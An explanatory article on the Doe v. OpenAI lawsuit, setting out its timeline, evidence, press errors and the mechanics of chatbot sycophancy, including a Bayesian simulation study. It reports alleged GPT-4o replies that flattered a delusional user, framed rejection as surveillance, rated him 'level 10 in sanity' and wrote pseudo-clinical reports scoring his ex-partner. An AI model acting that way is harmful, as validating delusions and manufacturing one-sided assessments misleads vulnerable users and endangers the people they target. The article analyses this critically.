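# Doe v. OpenAI: the stalking victim's lawsuit over ChatGPT and her ex-partner's delusions

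## The people, the events and the sources

On 9 April 2026 an anonymous woman sued OpenAI, maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. The case is *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, No. CGC-26-635725. She alleges that ChatGPT strengthened her ex-boyfriend's delusions and wrote the false psychological reports he used to harass her. She also alleges that OpenAI banned his account, restored it a day later, and failed to act when she reported him. She seeks damages and a court order changing how OpenAI runs ChatGPT.

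Most of what the public knows about the case comes from Doe's side. The main source is the *Complaint* (2026), which her law firm, Edelson PC, filed to open the lawsuit. No court has yet tested its allegations.

### The parties

The plaintiff, who goes by Jane Doe, lives in San Francisco and was the target of the harassment. The ChatGPT account at issue belonged to her ex-boyfriend, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur whom the complaint calls "the user". He paid for ChatGPT Pro, a premium subscription. The complaint blames GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024 and retired from ChatGPT in February 2026. Doe has not sued the user. Some coverage calls him "John Roe", a name that also appears in the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy's account of the first hearing, *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026).

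Four of the five defendants are parts of OpenAI. OpenAI Foundation, formerly OpenAI, Inc., is the nonprofit parent. OpenAI OpCo, LLC develops and sells ChatGPT, and OpenAI Holdings, LLC owns the underlying technology. OpenAI Group PBC is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It dates from a restructuring on 28 October 2025, two months after OpenAI restored the user's account, so the complaint names it as the successor to the companies that previously ran ChatGPT. The fifth defendant is Altman, whom the complaint accuses of bypassing safety protocols to speed up GPT-4o's launch in 2024.

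Edelson PC represents Doe, and Mayer Brown represents OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*, Edelson also represents the families of Adam Raine and Jonathan Gavalas, who link Raine's death by suicide to ChatGPT and Gavalas's to Google's Gemini.

Doe's anonymity may not last. American courts normally make people sue under their own names, and the law professor Eugene Volokh, who has opposed pseudonyms in other cases, asked her lawyers why this one should differ. They replied, in a response published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why the Pseudonymity in Doe v. OpenAI?* (2026), that the user believes in a broad conspiracy against him, has threatened to kill Doe, and would grow more dangerous if the case made his name public. They expected police to arrest him again soon and saw no need for pseudonyms after that. Volokh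 doubted that this justified even a temporary exception, since the user already knows who Doe is and the complaint could name her without naming him. He still chose not to contest pseudonyms that were expected to last only a few weeks.

### What happened, in order

The dates below come from Doe's court filings unless another source is named. The breakup is the only event the complaint doesn't date. Dupré's article for the technology site Futurism, *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*, puts it in 2024, citing the news site TechCrunch.

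- 2024: Doe and the user break up, and he talks the breakup through with ChatGPT (press reports).
- About April 2025: the harassment begins, going by Doe's statement in mid-November that it had lasted seven months.
- By July 2025: after months of heavy use of ChatGPT, the user believes he has invented a cure for sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep.
- July 2025: Doe urges him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional. He answers that he has never met anyone qualified to judge him.
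- 28 August 2025: OpenAI bans his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejects his appeal the same day.
- 29 August 2025: OpenAI restores the account and apologises to him.
- 13 November 2025: Doe emails OpenAI a report of the abuse and asks for a permanent ban (her lawyers call this email the Notice of Abuse).
- 14 November 2025: OpenAI replies that the report is "extremely serious and troubling". She receives nothing further.
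- 15 November 2025 to 6 January 2026: the user leaves Doe increasingly threatening voicemails, sends her and her family an encoded message about her disappearance, and texts her, "Who is going to kill you?"
- January 2026: police arrest him.
- Between January and April 2026: a criminal court finds him incompetent to stand trial.
- 8 April 2026: the criminal court orders his release.
- 9 April 2026: Doe sues.
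- 13 April 2026: Judge Harold Kahn orders OpenAI to keep the user's accounts suspended until a hearing on 6 May.

Dupré's date of around August 2025 for when the user became convinced of his sleep-apnea cure is too late. The user's July email to Doe already describes people reversing the condition with his "protocol", and a list of his files reproduced in the complaint includes one on disrupted breathing with 31 March 2025 in its name. The complaint also misstates two intervals. Doe's report came almost eleven weeks after the August events, not "nearly two months" as in the introduction, and OpenAI restored the account after one day, according to the text and the emails, not two as in one of the headings.

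### The criminal case

The arrest came less than two weeks after the text of 6 January. Prosecutors charged the user with four felony counts, which the complaint describes as communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. How the counts divide between the two offences is unclear. Neither the complaint nor the later request for an emergency order identifies the people he allegedly threatened or assaulted, or links the felonies to Doe. The conduct Doe complains of more closely matches a separate arrest warrant for misdemeanour (lesser) charges of electronic harassment and stalking. That warrant appears only in the request for the emergency order, Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for (1) a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), dated 10 April.

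A finding of incompetence to stand trial concerns whether a defendant can currently follow the proceedings and help his own lawyer, not whether he is guilty. The court ordered the user into a mental health facility, but the state took too long to move him there from the county jail, so on 8 April the court ordered his release. American constitutional law limits how long a state may jail someone who is waiting for this kind of treatment, which is why the application refers to a constitutional violation. The application also states that the charges were dismissed when his release was ordered, which the previous day's complaint does not mention.

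Doe's lawyers say that the user contacted her immediately. According to Dupré, one of the lawyers, J. Eli Wade-Scott, told the San Francisco Standard that the user had threatened Doe since getting out. Their firm told Volokh that she now had armed security.

The complaint partly blames OpenAI for the user's release, alleging that the company gave prosecutors no help although its records "could have kept him confined". This is among the weaker allegations. The plaintiff's own lawyers say he went free because the state missed a deadline for moving him, and it is hard to see how more evidence against him would have prevented his release. The filings also do not allege that prosecutors asked OpenAI for anything.

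### What Doe says it did to her

The complaint alleges that the user sent the reports to Doe's family, friends, colleagues and clients, and that he pursued her elderly parents and professional contacts across several states and countries. He also allegedly faked emails from her company's address, contacted her former employers, disclosed private medical information and threatened to damage her finances.

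Doe describes having panic attacks and being unable to sleep in her own home. She avoided public places, changed her contact details and obtained an Emergency Protective Order, a short-term court order for people in immediate danger. According to the complaint, she twice considered taking her own life because she thought it might be the only way to keep her ex-partner from killing her and her family.

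Doe says that with ChatGPT, the user could produce long, official-looking documents faster than she could answer them. In her report to OpenAI, she wrote that their authoritative tone also reinforced his beliefs.

She claims emotional distress, damage to her reputation, and losses to her business and career. She does not allege that he physically injured her, which is one reason why The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) is sceptical about most of her legal claims.

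### What the allegations rest on

A complaint sets out one side's version of the facts and the legal claims based on them. It is not evidence, and the defendant answers it later. In this complaint, Doe makes the allegations about herself from personal knowledge and all others "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for things a plaintiff believes but did not witness.

Doe's lawyers concede in the complaint's second footnote that she has no direct access to the chat logs, OpenAI's stored record of her ex-partner's conversations with ChatGPT. They worked from the letters and reports he sent her, his descriptions of the conversations, emails with OpenAI on which he copied her, and the changes she saw in his beliefs and behaviour.

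The emails are the most reliable of these sources. OpenAI's notices of the ban and the restoration are in writing, as are Doe's report and the company's reply. When Doe's lawyers asked for the emergency order, they attached copies to her declaration, a signed statement of what she knows first-hand. OpenAI can check all of them against its own files.

The psychological reports also exist, but the instructions that produced them are missing. The finished documents would look much the same whether ChatGPT generated the negative assessment of Doe itself or the user dictated it line by line and asked only for formatting.

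The evidence for what ChatGPT told the user about himself is even weaker. The best-known line in the case, that ChatGPT rated him a "level 10 in sanity", comes from his own July email to Doe. He may well have reported it accurately, but by Doe's account he was losing touch with reality when he wrote the email. The complaint also doesn't explain how Doe knows that the replies came from GPT-4o rather than another OpenAI model, and it switches between "GPT-4o" and "ChatGPT".

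A screenshot the user sent Doe in September 2025 shows why the missing logs matter. It lists a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation", which her lawyers cite as a sign of violent planning. Volokh read the exhibits and guessed that the title refers to the user's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women starves the fetus of oxygen. The complaint's list of the user's files supports this reading, since it includes a paper called "Fetal Asphyxiation from Maternal Sleep Apnea". The filings contain no such innocent explanation for another title in the screenshot, "Violence list expansion". When Doe sued, nobody outside OpenAI and the user could say what that conversation contained.

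Lawyers outside the case have already drawn conclusions from this incomplete material. In *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026), a report in the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, Robert Tauler called the causation "very attenuated", meaning the chain from ChatGPT's replies to Doe's injuries is long and weak. Nathan Mubasher thought the decision to restore the account was much harder for OpenAI to defend, because a human being made it "with full information". Doe's evidence doesn't establish that much, since the emails she holds show that OpenAI reversed itself but not what anyone there had read first. Some of this may soon become clearer, because Judge Kahn's order of 13 April also gave OpenAI until 17 April to hand the chat logs to Doe's lawyers.

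### Errors in the coverage

The most common mistake concerns how often Doe warned OpenAI. She sent one report, but The Decoder wrote that the company "reportedly ignored three separate warnings", which readers could easily take to mean that she wrote three times. The number comes from the complaint, which refers to "three separate signals". The first was an automated flag from OpenAI's own software classifier, indicating that the account appeared to break a usage policy. The second was the user's emails to the company's Trust and Safety team, which the complaint treats as plain evidence of his delusions. The third was Doe's report. Her lawyers contributed to the confusion by referring to "repeated warnings" in their application.

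The IBTimes UK headline *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* is wrong. Doe does not allege in her complaint that ChatGPT located her, and the user, as a former partner, already had her email address and phone number.

Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) is a careful report of the 13 April hearing, apart from two errors. It describes the user as leaving a mental health facility, but he was released because of the delay in getting him into one. It also states that ChatGPT encouraged him to send Doe death threats. A loosely worded sentence in the complaint's introduction can be read that way, but the complaint's detailed account quotes no such encouragement and alleges that he used ChatGPT to encode a threat.

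### OpenAI's first response

OpenAI made its first public statement on Friday 10 April, the day after Doe sued. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) printed a version in which a spokesperson said the company was reviewing the filing and had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts". The spokesperson also said that, for ChatGPT in general, OpenAI had kept improving its training to recognise distress, calm conversations down and point people to real-world support, and was working with mental health clinicians.

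In its statement, OpenAI neither admits nor denies the central allegations, and it does not explain why it restored the account in August or what happened to Doe's report in November. The Daily Journal presented the statement alongside an October 2025 blog post in which OpenAI said that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut undesirable responses by 65 to 80 per cent. Those figures are for GPT-5, a later model than the one Doe blames.

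The two sides also disagree about when OpenAI acted. The company said that it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI's lawyers that day, but they say OpenAI offered to suspend the account on 9 April, after they gave notice that they would seek a court order. The complaint, also filed on 9 April, says the user still had access. The one-day difference matters less than OpenAI's claim that it first learned of the problem in April. On 14 November, Doe had received a reply from OpenAI's support address to an email that named the user and gave his account's email address.

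## How GPT-4o could strengthen a user's delusions

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It can lead to delusion reinforcement, in which a chatbot's replies make a person's false, fixed belief stronger or more elaborate. This link needs explaining, because chatbots flatter many people who never develop delusions, but Doe's lawyers treat it as obvious. There is a plausible explanation, and OpenAI has confirmed parts of it.

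### How a chatbot learns to agree

OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes two stages of building ChatGPT. The model first learns to predict the next word in text from the internet. Human reviewers then rate sample replies, and further training makes the kinds of reply they prefer more likely. People tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree, even if nobody at OpenAI intends it. OpenAI warned in the same post that taking customisation to the extreme could create "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs".

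The training went visibly wrong in an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April. A week after the release, OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal (a score that training tries to maximise) based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the incident. OpenAI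 launched it anyway because users liked it in A/B tests, which give different versions to different people and compare the results.

The bad update lasted only a few days, so it can't explain months of delusion. One of the user's files on disrupted breathing was dated March, before the update. If the complaint is right that he was using GPT-4o, he mostly used the ordinary version, which OpenAI brought back after the update. The update matters more as evidence of what OpenAI knew, because by 2 May 2025, almost four months before it restored his account, the company had acknowledged in writing that this kind of behaviour raised mental health concerns.

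ChatGPT's memory can prolong the problem by storing details from one conversation and using them in later ones. A person with a false theory may open a new chat that already has the theory as background, so it gives him less of a second opinion than he might think. OpenAI listed memory among the changes that may together have made the April update sycophantic, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Doe's lawyers describe the feature but cite nothing that it stored about this user.

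Long conversations have a similar effect. A language model generates each reply from the text before it, and after hundreds of messages most of that text may consist of the person's theory and the model's earlier agreement with it. Further agreement is then likely. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (February 2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, explains that when a conversation outgrows what the model can process, ChatGPT drops part of it and gives priority to the newest and most relevant text. The dropped text could include an early objection.

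According to Edelson PC, OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become "less reliable in long interactions" and that GPT-4o "fell short" in recognising signs of delusion or emotional dependency. OpenAI banned and restored the user's account that same month. The complaint then mentions the retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 as if it were a further admission, but the retirement proves little by itself, since AI companies routinely retire older models.

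### How agreement misleads a rational listener

The last part of the process happens in the person's head, when he treats each agreeing reply as a new reason to believe. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of this. Their imaginary listener wants to know whether a claim is true and starts with no leaning either way. Each round of conversation then has four steps:

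1. The listener voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70 per cent sure of the claim, she argues for it 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot gathers a few relevant facts (two, in the simulations). Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. If it replies impartially, it picks one at random and reports it correctly. If it replies sycophantically, it picks or invents whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced.
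4. The listener revises her confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

π is the probability that a given reply is sycophantic. If the user voices the opposite view in the next round, the chatbot will back that view instead, because it has no aim of convincing her of anything in particular.

Suppose a man thinks there is an even chance that he has cured sleep apnea, when he hasn't. (The probabilities below come from the paper, but the example does not.) He assumes that the chatbot is impartial. A supportive fact has a 3/5 chance of turning up if the cure works and a 2/5 chance if it doesn't, so each supportive reply multiplies his odds by 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5. His odds go from 1 to 1 to 1.5 to 1 after one such reply, which is a probability of 60 per cent, and to 2.25 to 1 after two, or 69 per cent. After five he is at 88 per cent, and after twelve,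 just over 99. If he had started at 10 per cent, he would have needed seventeen to pass 99 per cent.

His arithmetic is correct, but he is mistaken about how the chatbot picked the twelve supportive facts. They would be good evidence if it had picked them at random. Because it chose them to match what he had already said, they are much weaker evidence than he thinks.

The same settings also explain why some listeners recover and others don't. The table below gives the calculated chance that the next reply supports the false claim, for chatbots that are always impartial and for chatbots that are always sycophantic.

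| Listener's confidence in the false claim | Impartial chatbot | Sycophantic, true facts only | Sycophantic, may invent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 75% | 40% | 52% | 75% |
| 90% | 40% | 59% | 90% |

Above 50 per cent, the replies push the listener further into error on average. An impartial chatbot moves every listener towards the truth. A sycophantic chatbot that sticks to true facts also moves an unsure listener towards the truth, but once her confidence in the false claim passes about 71 per cent, it starts to push her further into error.

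Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at eleven levels of sycophancy, from none to total, and counted how often the listener became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. With a completely sycophantic chatbot that could invent facts, it happened in half the conversations. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot. As a rough guide to how sycophantic real models are, they use a figure of 50 to 70 per cent from other researchers' tests.

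A comparison chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the listener's opinion, misled some listeners, but the sycophantic chatbot misled more at every level. Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true facts helped but did not solve the problem, because it could still select which ones to mention.

Warning the listener also helped. The researchers simulated a listener who knew that the chatbot might flatter her and tried to estimate how often it did. She ended up with a false belief much less often than an unwarned listener, but when 10 to 50 per cent of the replies were sycophantic, she still did so more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 per cent, the flattery became easier to spot and her risk fell. She could still be misled because the chatbot might agree with her either to flatter her or because she was right, and an unlucky run of replies could make it seem more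 likely that she was right. Flattery was harder for her to detect when the chatbot used true facts than when it invented them.

Real people don't always act on such a warning. The paper cites studies in which some participants who noticed the sycophancy became more sceptical, while others were happy with it. One described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

The simulations involved no human participants, and the simulated listener has no doctor, friend or ex-girlfriend to contradict the chatbot. The phrase "even an ideal reasoner" also makes the result sound stronger than it is, because the ideal reasoner takes every reply seriously, and a real person who dismisses what chatbots tell him would be safer. The simulated listener is also not deluded in the clinical sense, since enough contrary facts would change her mind.

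In the request for the emergency order, Doe's lawyers, Edelson PC, cite the paper and two news reports to support their claim that it is "widely documented" that ChatGPT has made real users psychotic, suicidal or violent. Because the paper reports a simulation, it can't document what happened to real users. It can show that the mechanism is coherent and doesn't depend on users being unusually gullible, which is useful to Doe but much less than her lawyers claim.

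### The alleged replies

According to the complaint, GPT-4o called the user's sleep-apnea work a "remarkable breakthrough" that could "potentially save countless lives", which is ordinary sycophancy. When nobody in the medical industry took the invention seriously, GPT-4o then allegedly treated the rejection as evidence for his claim, telling him that he had "drawn the attention of powerful forces" and was "being watched and warned". This goes beyond anything in the simulation, where a listener would have counted the rejection against the claim. A person who accepts GPT-4o's explanation loses his main way of finding out that he is wrong, because he now takes both praise and rejection as support for his theory.

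The helicopter claim is similar to the case of the chatbot that reports only true facts, since there may well have been helicopters near his home. The alleged error is that GPT-4o treated them as evidence of surveillance. It is unclear from the complaint whether he or the model raised that idea first. If he did and the model agreed, that is sycophancy. If the model raised it unprompted, sycophancy doesn't explain much, and OpenAI would have a different and probably more serious problem.

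The "level 10 in sanity" score is circular because ChatGPT could not examine him and had little information beyond what he had typed or uploaded. Yet he answered Doe's advice to see a professional by citing the score, treating the chatbot's agreement as a reason not to consult anyone else.

The complaint's version of these events is neater than the one in his email. In the complaint's introduction, he asks GPT-4o's opinion about seeing a professional, and it gives him the sanity score instead of urging him to get help. In the email, as reproduced by Edelson PC, he calls Doe's suggestion "a good idea" and writes that he asked AI to help with the requirements for such a person. He then concludes that nobody he knows is qualified. He mentions the score later, in a passage about his research. According to the complaint, GPT-4o was also "insisting" that replicating him would take nine specialists.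 In the email, he had asked for a list of every skill needed to replicate his knowledge, and he may have counted the nine himself.

He wrote in the email that ChatGPT "used to tell me I was metabolically broken", even after he uploaded what he called clinical proof of his "426 RMR". RMR normally stands for resting metabolic rate, the energy a body uses at rest. If he meant kilocalories a day, 426 is roughly a quarter of a typical figure for a man, so it was reasonable for the chatbot to reply that something was wrong. It later accepted his findings, which he credited to "thousands of hours of consistent, reproducible input".

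By the user's own account, ChatGPT contradicted him for some time, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint's opening allegation that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "to never say no". But his account supports Doe's narrower argument that the safeguards weaken over long use. He thought he had persuaded ChatGPT with data. ChatGPT does not retrain itself for a single customer, so more likely, his theory had filled the conversation and the stored memories, OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime, or he had learned which questions got the answers he wanted. Even 2,000 hours would mean eight hours a day for 250 days, so he may also have exaggerated.

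### Did OpenAI remove a rule against false premises?

Doe's lawyers say these replies resulted from a deliberate change. They allege that OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines instructed ChatGPT to refuse harmful content and reject false premises, and that OpenAI had removed both protections by the time it released GPT-4o. The published documents support only part of this account.

The refusal rule existed. Fortune (2023) reported on guidelines with that date, under which ChatGPT was supposed to decline requests for inappropriate content, such as material that promotes hate or glorifies violence. The evidence for the false-premise rule is weaker, because the complaint paraphrases the rule without quoting it. The complaint's phrase "bright-line safeguards" also makes the guidelines sound like controls built into the product, but OpenAI described them at the time as instructions for the human reviewers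 who rated sample replies.

OpenAI published the first edition of its *Model Spec* on 8 May 2024. In one example, under the heading "Don't try to change anyone's mind", a person asks, "So you know how the Earth is flat?", and the approved reply is that scientists agree it is roughly a sphere. When the person insists, the approved reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. So the model was supposed to correct a false premise once and then let it go.

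The complaint's best-known quotation from the document is misleading. The complaint alleges that the 2024 edition replaced the old refusals with a general policy of keeping people talking, even about their mental health, and quotes the words "not change or quit the conversation". Those words appear only in the guidance on mental health, directly after an instruction to encourage people to seek support. The examples show that the words are meant to stop the model from turning away people in distress. In one, a user writes that they might kill themselves, and OpenAI marks as wrong a reply in which the model says it isn't comfortable with the subject and would rather discuss something else.

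In the February 2025 edition, "never change or quit the conversation" ends a sentence that also tells the model to avoid unrealistic reassurances and diagnoses. Rating a man in crisis "level 10 in sanity" would arguably violate the sentence that Doe's lawyers quote against OpenAI.

They also allege that OpenAI weakened the rules in that edition by removing suicide and self-harm from the disallowed-content category. OpenAI did put self-harm in a separate section on risky situations, but the instruction not to encourage or enable self-harm remained, and neither customers nor developers could override it.

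The complaint's account of the February 2025 changes leaves out the most relevant one, a new section headed "Don't be sycophantic". The 2024 edition had marked some flattering answers as wrong, but the list of defaults in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) has no heading on sycophancy. In the new section, OpenAI told the model not to change its position "solely to agree with the user", and to act as a firm sounding board when people ask for criticism of their ideas. Customers could override the section with explicit instructions. Even so, OpenAI was, at least on paper, strengthening its rules against sycophancy when Doe's lawyers say it was abandoning them.

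Her lawyers could have made a better argument from the same document. It still tells the model not to press a point about the flat Earth with someone who won't listen. In another example, a person grows frustrated during a long conversation and doesn't want to hear both sides. The approved reply promises to focus on "framing things from your perspective" for the rest of the conversation. That may be polite in a chat about politics, but with someone who has a delusion, it amounts to giving up on correcting it.

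It is also unclear how much either edition of the Model Spec influenced GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it had not yet used the document in that form, although parts of it came from earlier training guidance. In 2025 it wrote that its models did not yet fully reflect the document. The alleged replies look more like a failure to follow OpenAI's rules than a result of them. The product may still have had a design defect, but the published rules are poor evidence that OpenAI intended one.

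### Which came first, the illness or the chatbot?

The user may have been falling ill anyway, and his heavy use of ChatGPT may have been a symptom. This explanation is simpler and fits most of these facts. People in a manic state often sleep little, write a great deal and overrate their own ideas, and ChatGPT is available at any hour. The "metabolically broken" passage gives this explanation some support. He evidently held unusual beliefs about his own body while ChatGPT was still contradicting him, so its later agreement can't have created them.

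Case reports can't establish whether ChatGPT strengthens delusions. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases collected by the Human Line Project, a support group, as well as at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits. These numbers show that the problem is not confined to one man, but they have no comparison group. Some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users will develop psychosis in any given month regardless of what the chatbot tells them.

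Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. But he was already taking ketamine, which can itself distort a person's sense of reality, and he increased his intake on the chatbot's advice. His ketamine use makes his case weaker evidence against the illness-first explanation.

OpenAI reported that its newer model, GPT-5, gave better replies. This suggests that a company can train a model to respond better, but it does not show how many people got worse because of older models' replies.

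Both explanations can be true. In the table above, a sycophantic chatbot does the most harm to listeners who already lean heavily towards the false claim. If illness alone had made the user 90 per cent confident in such a claim, an impartial chatbot would on average have lowered his confidence and a sycophantic one would have raised it. This assumes that evidence could still move him, which becomes less likely as a delusion hardens. Doe's claims do not require ChatGPT to have made him ill. She alleges that it was a substantial factor in her injuries, and making an existing illness worse could be enough for that.

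The chat logs are the best place to look for whether his illness or ChatGPT's replies made his delusions grow. If the illness alone was responsible, his claims should have grown at much the same pace whether or not the replies agreed with him, and they should also appear in what he wrote elsewhere. If the replies were responsible, new ideas such as the surveillance should appear first in ChatGPT's text and only later in his own. His medical history and people who knew him before 2025 would help date the start of the illness.

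His time in custody is a cruder test, since he presumably had no access to ChatGPT in jail. The court still found him incompetent to stand trial, so his condition evidently did not clear up at once without the chatbot. This is only weak evidence that the illness came first, because delusions are hard to dispel whatever started them and jail is a bad place to recover.

To test whether flattery strengthens false beliefs in users generally, researchers would ideally assign people at random to a flattering or neutral chatbot and compare how their beliefs changed. They could ethically do this with healthy volunteers and harmless beliefs, but not with people who are becoming psychotic. OpenAI may already have more realistic data from its A/B tests of the April 2025 update, which gave some users the more sycophantic model and others the old one. The company could compare the two groups' later messages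 for signs of delusion. The exposure may have been too short to show much, but users' illness could not have affected which version they got.

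## The false psychological reports and the encoded threat

The user also asked ChatGPT about the breakup, and the complaint alleges that it took his side again. These conversations produced documents that read like psychological assessments of Doe, which he sent to people she knew. The conversations remain private, but some of the documents are public. *Declaration of Jane Doe* (Doe, 2026) includes redacted copies of two, and Edelson PC describes those and two others in the complaint.

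### One report from start to finish

"Pathology by Projection: The Diagnostic Misuse Report", numbered Paper 6, grew out of the user's complaint that Doe had treated him as mentally ill. He made this complaint in an email to her on 2 August 2025, in which he also shared his "level 10 in sanity" score. He wrote that whatever he told her had only brought him "increased diagnosis, increased pathology".

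ChatGPT wrote up this grievance in the form of a journal article, with an abstract, a timeline, an ethical analysis and recommendations. The timeline lists five psychiatric labels that Doe had supposedly applied to him, including bipolar II disorder and anosognosia (being unable to recognise one's own illness). It is unknown whether she used them. In the email he was answering, she had told him that she wasn't there to "armchair diagnose" him.

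The report then gives hostile names to the things she allegedly did. It calls her worry about him "weaponized concern", asking professionals for advice "outsourced interventions", and talking to his family and friends "narrative contamination". In its conclusion, the report calls trying to get him help "covert psychological abuse", which it attributes to her own unprocessed trauma. It omits her side and the possibility that he might be ill.

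The report cites his blood oxygen, exhaled carbon dioxide and resting metabolic rate as evidence that he was well. These measurements can't show whether he is deluded. The report also describes him as having documented psychological stability, but on 13 July he had written to Doe that he had feared for his life for 42 months and that a noise in the hall would make his heart race. He dated the fear to February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

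According to Doe, he then sent the reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients, and to business associates, managers and "his entire family". There is fairly good evidence that he circulated them, since Doe swears to it and has copies. The filings don't show who received which report, except for one scored analysis that she singled out in her November email to OpenAI. Her declaration includes no statement from any recipient, so what her colleagues and clients thought of the reports is still unknown.

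### The four reports and their scores

| Report | Alleged verdict on Doe | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Pathology by Projection: The Diagnostic Misuse Report" | She abused him by treating him as ill | None in the public copy |
| "Mirror of Divergence: Psychoanalytic Interactions Profile" | She was dishonest, manipulative and at fault | 96% for him, 26% for her |
| "[Doe] Behavioral Score Report — Strict Mode Edition" | She lied and never admitted any share of the blame | 26% |
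| "Reputation, Remittance, and Rupture: The [Doe] Dynamic" | Fear for her reputation overrode her ethics | None in the public copy |

The Behavioral Score Report rates Doe on twelve "dimensions", including "Ethical Boundary Integrity" and "Truthfulness in Entry Contacts". The complaint identifies no ChatGPT setting called "Strict Mode", though the name suggests a more rigorous one. The phrase also appears in a dossier praising the user's own skills, so it probably came from his standing instructions or earlier chats.

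"Reputation, Remittance, and Rupture" lists its citation style as "Symbolic + Clinical APA hybrid (pending)". APA style is the American Psychological Association's format for references, and no such hybrid exists. The document doesn't cite any research.

The label "$3,000/hr" comes from the same report's byline, where it describes an "Analytical AI Framework". Edelson PC treats the byline as a false claim of independence. The full byline weakens that reading because it names a human co-author first. The name is redacted but is presumably the user's. A colleague of Doe's who read the byline would have known that a person, probably her ex-partner, had helped write the report.

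The complaint refers to "dozens" of reports about Doe. The public copies are numbered 6 and 13, so the series was long, but other papers in it may have been about her ex-partner's theories of breathing rather than Doe.

### Where the clinical format came from

Doe may have given him the idea without meaning to. He listened only to ChatGPT's advice, so on 28 July 2025 she suggested that, since he trusted it, he paste in one of his own emails along with a prompt she had written. In the prompt, she asked for an analysis of the writer's mental state from a "clinical psycholinguistic and cognitive neuroscience perspective" and asked whether an outside opinion would help.

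He replied that she had sent him the prompt before and that he had modified, used and improved it. In the same email, he mentioned that he had sent her psychological evaluations of them both. The complaint quotes this email at length but stops before the passage about the prompt.

This passage will probably help OpenAI, because it suggests that GPT-4o used clinical language because the user asked for it. It doesn't explain the reports' verdicts on Doe. Her prompt was for a message submitted by the person who wrote it, and it didn't ask for scores or a judgement of anyone else. The subject changed from the user to Doe somewhere between her prompt and the finished reports, and the chat logs should show who changed it.

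They may also show whether he or ChatGPT first came up with the excuse for his insults. According to the complaint, ChatGPT described his obscene abuse of Doe as a "strategic move designed to sever emotional ties" for the good of both. In his email of 13 July he gave her much the same excuse, calling the insults a "ruse" to make her stop trying to help him. ChatGPT may only have polished an excuse he supplied, but it would be much worse for OpenAI if he was repeating one that ChatGPT had given him.

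### Why the scores measure nothing

In her November email to OpenAI, Doe reported a score of "31.2 out of 120", which is exactly 26 per cent, the figure in two of the four reports. The filings don't set out the scale, but twelve dimensions of ten points each would make 120. If that was the scale, Doe averaged 2.6 out of ten, and the user's 96 per cent would be 115.2 points.

The decimal point makes the result look like a measurement. A psychological test score is meaningful only if everyone who takes the test gets the same questions. Researchers also have to check that repeated testing gives similar results and that the scores correspond to something outside the test, such as a diagnosis or later behaviour. They then compare the individual with a large group. Nobody had done any of this for "Truthfulness in Entry Contacts". The Behavioral Score Report also calls 26 per cent a "D- equivalent",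 but American schools usually put a D- at around 60 per cent, so 26 is a clear fail.

The user had an answer to this kind of objection. "The reports are reproducible," he told Doe in August. "Just give the AI your inbox and tell it the truth." He may have been right that ChatGPT would give similar scores again, but that wouldn't show the scores were accurate, because a chatbot given the same one-sided story twice is likely to reach the same verdict. The second appearance of 26 per cent doesn't confirm the first either, since ChatGPT could have carried the figure over from an earlier chat or from a report he pasted in.

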